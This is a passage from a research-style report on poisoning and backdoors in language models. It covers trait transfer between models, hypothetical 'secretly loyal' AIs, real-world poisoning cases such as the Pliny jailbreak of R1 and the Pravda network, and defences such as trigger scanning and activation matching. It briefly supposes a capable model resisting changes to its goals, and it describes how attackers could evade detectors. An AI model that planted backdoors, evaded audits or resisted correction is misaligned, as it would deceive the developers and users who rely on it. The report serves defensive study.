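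Cloud and colleagues explained this by the student and teacher having started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly *J*δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this movement and δ is

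δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, then, the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away in that direction, and the trait may come along. If the student started from different parameters, δ no longer describes the difference between the two models and the argument fails.

Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, but it was usually much weaker. They fine-tuned many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with controls whose teachers had no favourite. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median rise among those students. All the models are versions of Pythia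 with 160 million parameters, except in the last two rows.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
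| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family of models | 14% | 2.5 points |

Relatedness mattered less within the OLMo family, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different starting parameters and pretraining data. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language, so a developer might not get the same results in practice.

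Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The teacher's preference for an animal evidently makes some numbers slightly more frequent in its lists, and in some models this is enough to influence the student.

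The effect is less dependable than it may appear from these figures. Nief and colleagues found that, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the transfer appeared only with certain settings of the fine-tuning method LoRA and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained the whole of a much smaller Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary, but the training method matters.

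The student's system prompt mattered too. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as during fine-tuning, and in 12.9% when it had no system prompt. A trait that passes between models in this way can therefore depend on a cue that nobody planned.

### Would a loyalty reach the next model?

Developers often train a new model to imitate an old model's probabilities for the next token, but rarely train one on lists of numbers from an old model. Tang and colleagues tested a version of imitation training in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest Pythia model passed it to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters. This matters when one model replaces another, because the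 new model is often larger.

However, the data was somewhat related to bears even though the text never mentioned them, because the teacher's probabilities covered every possible next token, including animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out in a restricted version of the training, transfer fell sharply, with almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

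Serving someone's interests is also much more complex than liking an animal, because a loyal model has to recognise opportunities and choose suitable actions. None of these experiments passed on anything that complex. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire the teacher's trait along with related ones. If a loyalty were passed on this imprecisely, the successor might favour the wrong government, or all governments of a certain type.

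The same problem could arise when an attacker first trains the loyalty into a model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites emergent misalignment as a precedent, and notes that a model with such obvious faults would be easy to detect. But it says this is unlikely to stop an attacker, because the narrow loyalties that researchers have built mostly behaved as intended. Lamerton and Roger's main models almost never favoured the wrong politician, although one that they trained on a simpler dataset did so in 19% of tests.

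Clean training is another obstacle, because companies keep training their models after release. A loyalty would have to survive that training as well as reach the next model. As with backdoors, its survival would probably depend on the payload. Clean data might counteract a loyalty that affects many kinds of behaviour more than it counteracts a single command. A capable model might also resist changes to its goals, but that would add another ability to those the scenario already requires.

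A single attacker is unlikely to have compromised every leading company, so people who suspected one company's model could have other companies' models check its work. A hidden loyalty might show up as a disagreement between them. This works only while several companies have models of similar ability, and the post's author thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead.

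## Which poisoning attempts are known outside the laboratory?

Secretly loyal models are still only a prediction, but people have tried to manipulate working systems through their training data for at least a decade. The effects of those attempts are much harder to establish. To show that poisoned data changed a model, someone has to compare it with a version trained without that data, or find behaviour that only that data could have taught it. Outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial system, because they can't see its training data and many chatbots also search the web. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have just looked it up rather than learned it in training.

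### Systems that learn from the public

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that messages are or are not spam. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is the clearest real example of an attempted drift attack. Bursztein gave no figure for how much the filter changed, so we don't know whether any extra spam got through.

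In the VirusTotal case, there is more evidence about the data but less about the motive. VirusTotal is a service where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how many antivirus products flag it, and security companies also use its files to train their detectors. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family in 2020. They traced it to a batch of samples uploaded within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compilation time. Someone had evidently used a program to generate mutated copies of one original file.

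Many of the copies didn't run, yet several antivirus companies classified them as that ransomware. ATLAS concludes that the samples poisoned the data used to train detectors. The inference is reasonable, but nobody published a comparison of a detector before and after training on the samples. The uploader is unknown and could have been testing the antivirus products rather than trying to corrupt them. Any effect on a detector would have been a standing shift in its behaviour, but not necessarily a gradual one, because the samples arrived in one burst.

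Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case and probably the most misleading. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. People often cite it as data poisoning, as Stuart Millar, an AI engineer at the security company Rapid7, did in an interview with The Stack.

However, many of Tay's worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Tay also wrote some offensive replies of its own, but these could have come from the public data Microsoft trained it on or from earlier messages in the same conversation. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and never published an analysis of what Tay had learned from its users. Tay may well have learned something from them, but we can't tell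 how much from the posts alone.

### Did someone plant a backdoor in DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that one person "successfully backdoored" R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. If true, this would be the first known backdoor that an outsider planted in a major language model through public web data. Their only source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025).

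Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known writer of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Pliny keeps a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The blog post describes a short prompt that told R1 to look into Pliny's work on "liberating" models and then behave like a liberated model. R1 complied. Figueroa and Pliny report that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the GitHub collection.

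They describe no test that would support this conclusion over other explanations, such as R1 finding the text through search. At about the same time, Pliny used a similar trick to jailbreak Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stack reports that Pliny said this attack used the model's search tool to fetch text "seeded into the internet months ago". Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, called it indirect prompt injection and added that it would become data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages. The Qwen case shows that the same text can produce the same result without any training on it, though it doesn't prove that R1 used search too.

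Even with search off, R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and all 50 worked. One more successful prompt is therefore weak evidence that someone planted a weakness.

Pliny's prompt also differs from the triggers in laboratory studies because it describes the behaviour it asks for. A random string has no meaning apart from the poison, so if the string produces the payload, the model must have learned the link. But a model that was trained on a few news articles about Pliny, or could infer what "liberated" meant, might comply with Pliny's prompt without having been trained on the GitHub collection. In that case, training would have supplied some useful knowledge but not a backdoor.

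The timing doesn't show whether R1 picked up the text in training or through search either. Figueroa and Pliny point to a July 2024 prediction that text planted online would take about six months to affect new models. R1's release roughly six months later fits that prediction, but search engines had the same six months to index the text.

DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it offline and rule out retrieval. A tester could then replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If the prompt worked just as well, the name would not be a trigger. If it worked much less well, the tester could check whether the model can complete distinctive passages from the GitHub collection, which would suggest that it had trained on them. Until someone reports such tests, the simplest explanation is that R1 had weak safeguards and interpreted the prompt roughly as its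 writer intended.

### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign to influence language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish only posts copied in bulk from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by the Finnish company CheckFirst, counts 15,046,455 articles from June 2023 to 28 October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. In the last month of that period, the network added about 18,000 articles a day. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the websites kept publishing.

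The evidence that the network is aimed at AI is strong but indirect. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, concluded that the network publishes to affect chatbots rather than to reach human readers. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea, but it didn't come from the people who run the network. Mass publishing also has other possible uses, such as raising the network's search ranking or impressing whoever pays for it.

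Whatever the intention, the articles have to get into training data before they can change a model. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports an audit of Common Crawl, the public web archive. The audit found only 37 archived articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes its pages easier to collect by giving web crawlers a full directory of them, and Common Crawl began collecting them much faster in late 2024.

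Common Crawl's monthly releases each contain about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up only 1 in 50,000. But as with planted brand preferences, their share of the text on the same subject probably matters more. Forty thousand articles can't do much to change how a model describes Russia as a whole, but a few dozen might make up most of its training text about an invented scandal in a small town.

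For the Pravda network, DFRLab has shown only that the articles are in the archive, although it concludes that training data "has already been compromised". It acknowledges that developers' filters may keep archived pages out of a model's training data. It also cites the 250-document study, but that study used a rare trigger, while Pravda articles compete with other reporting on most of their subjects.

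DFRLab could not test directly whether a model had learned from the network. Instead, it gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has not been trained to act as an assistant, and checked whether the model could continue the article word for word. An exact continuation would be good evidence of memorisation, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

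The same method did produce results for other propaganda, which show how uneven the path from archive to model is:

- Llama reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- It could not reproduce articles from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
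- It knew nothing of the articles on several sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Those sites load their text with JavaScript, so Common Crawl had archived only empty pages. Llama did reproduce a press release from Chinese state television that had been distributed as ordinary text.

The RT article is the only one of these Russian examples where DFRLab found that a model had learned the text. Like the Chinese state media discussed earlier, RT presumably wrote it for human readers. A model that can continue an article from its first sentence won't necessarily state the article's claims as fact, so the test doesn't show what an assistant built on Llama would say if someone asked about the laboratories.

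A much larger count of Pravda pages is less reliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains and found nearly 2 million matches from 2024 alone. But "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and long-established newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine use it in their names. About two thirds of the matches were in Slovak or Ukrainian, and some dated from 2013, ten years before the earliest articles in CheckFirst's collection. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matches as hardcore propaganda.

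Brandizzi also found 30 matches per million documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from Nvidia, and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He takes this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda. More likely, many matches are real newspaper articles, which a quality filter ought to keep.

Some developers do remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a Latvian company built for 34 European languages. The company blocked web domains linked to Russian propaganda, but still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian text in what was left. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. This must have removed honest Russian writing on the same subjects too. The company did not test how the deletion changed the model's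 answers.

### What the chatbot audits measure

Most claims that the Pravda network has "infected" AI rest on tests of finished chatbots. NewsGuard published the best-known test in March 2025, reporting that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

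Critics soon got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025. They asked each question four times from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda website. Four of those 34 used the citation to support the claim. Most of the others cast doubt on the claim, though about a third of them presented the website as one side of a genuine disagreement.

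The two figures differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as false. They also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions. Their own list had five of NewsGuard's questions, five about very specific claims from Pravda articles, and three about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked.

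Almost all the citations came in response to the obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is *data voids*, subjects on which little reliable information is available, rather than "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of false text for models to pick up. But the two explanations describe different parts of the same process, since an attacker could groom models by filling data voids. The paper itself notes that some voids may be artificial.

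Neither audit can show what the models learned in training. All the chatbots in the critics' study could search the web, and each determined when to do so, according to Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *Additional methodological details appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”*. A citation shows that a chatbot found a page, but a model could repeat a claim learned in training without citing anything. The pattern of obscure questions doesn't separate search from training either, because poisoned training text should also have the most effect where there is little competing text. NewsGuard itself wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search more than training.

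NewsGuard's more recent figures cover false news in general. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. The tested claims change with the news, so these figures can't show whether the Pravda network is becoming more or less effective.

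A test in mid-July 2026 had a more reassuring result. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of results from a traditional search engine. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

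All six chatbots had web access, and the stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One was about an attack on a Ukrainian monastery in June, weeks before the test. The models' training data is very unlikely to have included it, so their mistakes and corrections must have come mainly from the web pages they retrieved. For at least one chatbot, Claude, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers that failed.

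Chatbots do far worse on subjects that reliable media haven't covered. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose such subjects for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning or named the Russian source. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

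Mistral's answers were also inconsistent. When GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, the answer was sometimes yes and sometimes that there was no evidence for the claim. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating propaganda is therefore poor evidence of what the model has learned.

GDI also ran a small test that comes closer to separating the possible causes, repeating 34 of the questions with 191 suspect websites blocked from Claude's search. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 answers before the block and appeared for only one after it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Training could explain this, but the claims may also have spread to sites that weren't blocked, or Claude may have agreed because of how the questions were worded. The 34 answers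 are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The British think tank Demos also examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, while 52% directly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Demos calls the cause "RAG poisoning", another term for retrieval poisoning (RAG stands for "retrieval-augmented generation"). That term describes most of what these audits have found more accurately than "data poisoning" does.

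To measure a training effect, auditors would have to switch search off and put the same questions to models trained before and after the network's articles entered Common Crawl. Newer models also differ in many other ways, so training one open model with and without the articles would isolate their effect better. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that models may answer such questions much better when their training data includes fact-checking articles. This suggests that false articles could also have an effect where nobody has written a correction.

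### Poisoning as protest

Artists and opponents of AI have tried to poison models to stop companies from using their work, or to damage the models. The best-tested tool is Nightshade, which a team at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns something different from what a person sees. For example, a picture may still look like a dog but train an image generator to associate the word "dog" with cats. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator.

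Nightshade's effect depends on the user asking for the targeted concept, so it falls between a triggered attack and a standing shift. People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in its first five days, but downloads don't show how many altered pictures reached a training set. The researchers measured the damage in models they had poisoned themselves. A company could also filter the pictures out. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, a program that recognised almost all Nightshade pictures in tests and could remove the changes.

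Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a broader aim. According to its website, the group wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it considers a threat to humanity. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and these lead AI companies' web crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a member of the group told a reporter that its members work for major US AI companies. Landymore adds that it is unclear how many websites will join or how easily companies can filter the code out.

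The earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that Poison Fountain will do much harm. Clean data dilutes general damage much more than it weakens a backdoor, and the leading companies have enormous amounts of clean code. They can also run and test code before training, which exposes many errors. To do much harm, Poison Fountain would therefore need far more poisoned data than someone planting a single trigger, or would have to reach developers who do little filtering.

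Other activists make up stories. The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post false claims disguised as ordinary personal accounts, which AI companies value as training data. Their best-known success was getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was probably retrieval poisoning, since such summaries draw on current search results. It misled people searching for news rather than harming the companies the group opposes. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of such "collateral damage".

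The table gives the kind of attack in each case and the evidence that it changed a trained model.

| Case | Kind of attack | Was a change in a trained model shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Drift attack through false user reports | Only intended. Google described the attempts but not their effect. |
| Tay, 2016 | Standing shift through conversations | Inferred. Repetition on command explains many of the posts. |
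| VirusTotal, 2020 | Possible standing shift from one burst of altered samples | Inferred from the data. The motive is unknown. |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Alleged triggered attack | Inferred, on weak evidence. Retrieval or poor safeguards could explain it. |
| Pravda network, since 2023 | Standing shift on many subjects | Probably intended. The articles are in a web archive, but the audits mostly measure search. |
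| RT article in Llama 3.1, 2023 | Propaganda, probably for human readers | Memorisation shown, but not a change in the model's answers to questions. |
| Nightshade, since 2024 | Shift tied to a chosen concept | Shown in the laboratory, only intended outside it. |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Standing shift that makes models less capable | Only intended. |
| Reddit's r/poison, 2026 | Standing shift through false stories | Only intended. The known success was in a search summary. |

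## How can a hidden trigger be found or disabled?

Someone who suspects a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, guessing it is impractical. There are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, strings of ten lower-case letters. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four and a half years, even if the tester already knew that the trigger was ten letters long.

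Ordinary tests of ability don't reveal a hidden trigger, because the model behaves normally on them. The fully trained, poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents built by Hu and colleagues began 67.2% of test commands correctly, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent.

Real backdoors are often easier to set off than the calculation suggests, because something close to the trigger may also work. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested models with a five-token trigger by giving them only some of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the payload about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker had never used as triggers could also produce the harmful responses. If one token is enough, a tester can try every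 token in the model's vocabulary, often a few tens of thousands, but if two are needed, there are more than a billion combinations.

Testers may also meet a naturally arising trigger by chance. Suppose one test task in 1,000 happens to contain the trigger, and the payload then appears half the time, as it did with the file-path trigger in the largest agent. The chance of seeing the payload at least once in *N* tasks is

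1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)*ᴺ*

which is about 39% for 1,000 tasks and over 99% for 10,000. The testers would still have to notice one bad command among thousands of good ones. They would also have to use the right kind of task, and a company that isn't the attacker's target may never type the target's name in a file path.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

A developer who controls the training data can try to remove poisoned text before training. Provenance records help trace a bad source, but a filter relies on the text itself, so it can work only if poisoned text looks different from clean text.

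*ONION*, an existing method, looks for words that don't belong in a prompt. It removes each word in turn and uses a small language model to check whether the remaining text becomes much more predictable. If it does, ONION deletes the word before the main model reads the prompt. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested ONION on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that answered rudely when triggered. When the trigger was a rare word, the attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 29.4%. When it was a particular sentence structure, the rate fell only from 96.3% to 86.6%, since no single word was out of place.

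ONION cleans prompts rather than training data, but a filter for training data that looks for odd words has the same weakness. It would probably miss the technical prose about ordinary-looking file paths that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the training examples instead of deciding which ones to remove. The model may drop or change a trigger even if it doesn't detect it, which breaks the trigger's link with the payload.

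Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting fine-tuning data as a defence against backdoors. For each training example, their method finds similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide to what safe text looks like. The developer then trains on the rewritten examples. The tests covered four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of backdoor, all meant to make a model obey harmful requests.

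| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% |
| Best defence that changes how the finished model chooses tokens | 49.0% |
| Defence that changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% |

Rewriting raised the total time for training and testing one 8-billion-parameter model from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. In a separate test on clean data, it didn't lower any model's average score on seven standard benchmarks. But a backdoor that works 31% of the time is still dangerous. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that trusted examples make a safe rewrite more likely, but their proof doesn't put an upper limit on how often an attack can succeed.

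The method also reduced the damage from poison without a trigger. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, raised the share of harmful test requests that Llama-3.1-8B obeyed from 2.1% to 72.0%. With rewriting, the share was 33.4%.

A rewriting model can recognise harmful requests fairly easily, but a slanted opinion may look acceptable. Graf and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed nearly all unnatural poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that one company was better than another. Their rewriting model's instructions covered prose quality but not safety, so they did not require it to change the meaning.

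Their results for a backdoor meant to produce unsafe answers are more worrying. The trigger rarely survived rewriting, but the unsafe content remained in 70.0% of the documents. A model trained on the rewritten documents could therefore give unsafe answers even without the trigger, though this would at least be easier to find than behaviour that depends on a secret cue.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

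The defences above can fail against an attacker who finds a new kind of poison. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no poison can change a given prediction if the attacker adds fewer than a stated number of examples.

Levine and Feizi introduced a widely used version in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The developer divides the training data into *k* parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed calculation on each example's contents determines its part, so adding poisoned examples can't move clean ones to other parts. All *k* classifiers then vote on the label for each new input.

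Each added example lands in one part and can therefore corrupt at most one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result can't change while the number of poisoned examples is below

(*a* − *b*)/2

Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a picture, with 800 votes for "stop sign" and 150 for "speed limit". The gap is 650, so no set of 324 added training examples can change the answer. Deleting an example also affects only one classifier, but altering one can affect two, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part of the training data.

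*Deep Partition Aggregation* certified at least half of its test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a classifier trained on clean data.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a small part of it. On a difficult task the classifiers make more mistakes and disagree more, which narrows the gap in votes and weakens the guarantee. Two later methods make better use of the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and uses each piece in several training sets. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote between the two leading labels, which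 raised the share of correct, certified predictions by up to 3 or 4 percentage points over the standard methods alone.

Certified voting would be very expensive for a large language model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the training text, and all of them would have to give the same answer. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so the models would probably have to vote on every token.

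But the proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example is enough to control a model. If a language model needs about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, an attacker would need about 1,500 to corrupt six models out of ten, even if they could choose which model trained on each document. A vote among ten models might therefore offer useful protection, though without a guarantee. An easier payload or a different training recipe could lower the number of documents needed.

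### Recovering the trigger from the model

People who download a finished model can't filter its training data, and usually can't see it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, developed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, including poison. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples this way, with the trigger included.
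2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring text into short candidate triggers, places each one before some ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score for a candidate *x* is a weighted sum

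*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

and a low score is suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, where attention is the mechanism that controls how strongly one token affects the processing of another. Poisoned models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt, which makes *A* small. *H* is the randomness of the output, which falls when the model switches to a fixed payload. *D* measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three.

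The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors whose payload was a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In the five models it missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 didn't rank it in the top ten. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. In one of those five, the trigger it recovered looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

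The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the payload, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. Step 4 used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a payload that produced neither, such as praise for a company in varied words, would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

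The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger. All the backdoors in the study came from fine-tuning, where the model trains on a small dataset, often repeatedly, so poison spread through pretraining may be harder to extract. With indirect poisoning, the full trigger never appears in the training data. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

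Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the payload, assuming that the tester already knows the bad action and wants to find what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a reinforcement learning method that trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

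### Looking for unusual internal activity

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. If a trigger makes the model do something different, its activations should differ too, sometimes before it writes anything. Detecting that difference is hard because it requires knowing what normal activations look like.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second model for comparison. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. For a new prompt *x*, the suspicion score is

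*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*′(*x*)‖

where *h* and *h*′ are the activations of the suspect and its copy, and the sum runs over the layers of the network.

The advantage of this method is that prompts close in meaning to the trigger also get high scores. One test backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on varied subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, although its prompts weren't obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would therefore have known which subject to investigate.

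An arbitrary string has no such neighbours. The trigger itself still produced a high score in all eight backdoored models, but an auditor can't test a trigger without knowing it. Some of the 518 groups were also deliberately close to the triggers, so a more general set of prompts might reveal less. The tested models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the poisoned model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. They conclude that this weakens the backdoor too much to be worthwhile, but many attackers would accept the result in one setting, where the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. However, it also fired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which would make it easier to discover by chance.

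Finding signs of a backdoor inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that changed from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them did not always stop the model from changing language, while removing certain other features did. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, which an auditor normally wouldn't.

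### Overwriting the backdoor with further training

A developer might try to train a backdoor away without finding it first. Clean training sometimes works, but it can also leave a backdoor almost untouched, as an earlier section explained. Kim and Lee compared three kinds of further training on the Llama 2 model described above, using only 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. The table shows the attack success rate.

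| Trigger | No defence | Clean training | Mixing with a clean model | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Another model's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Clean training removed only one of the four backdoors. Replacing half of the model's parameters with those of a clean model before the clean training helped more, but left the sentence-structure backdoor mostly intact. This method also requires a clean model of the same design.

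### Planting known triggers and removing them

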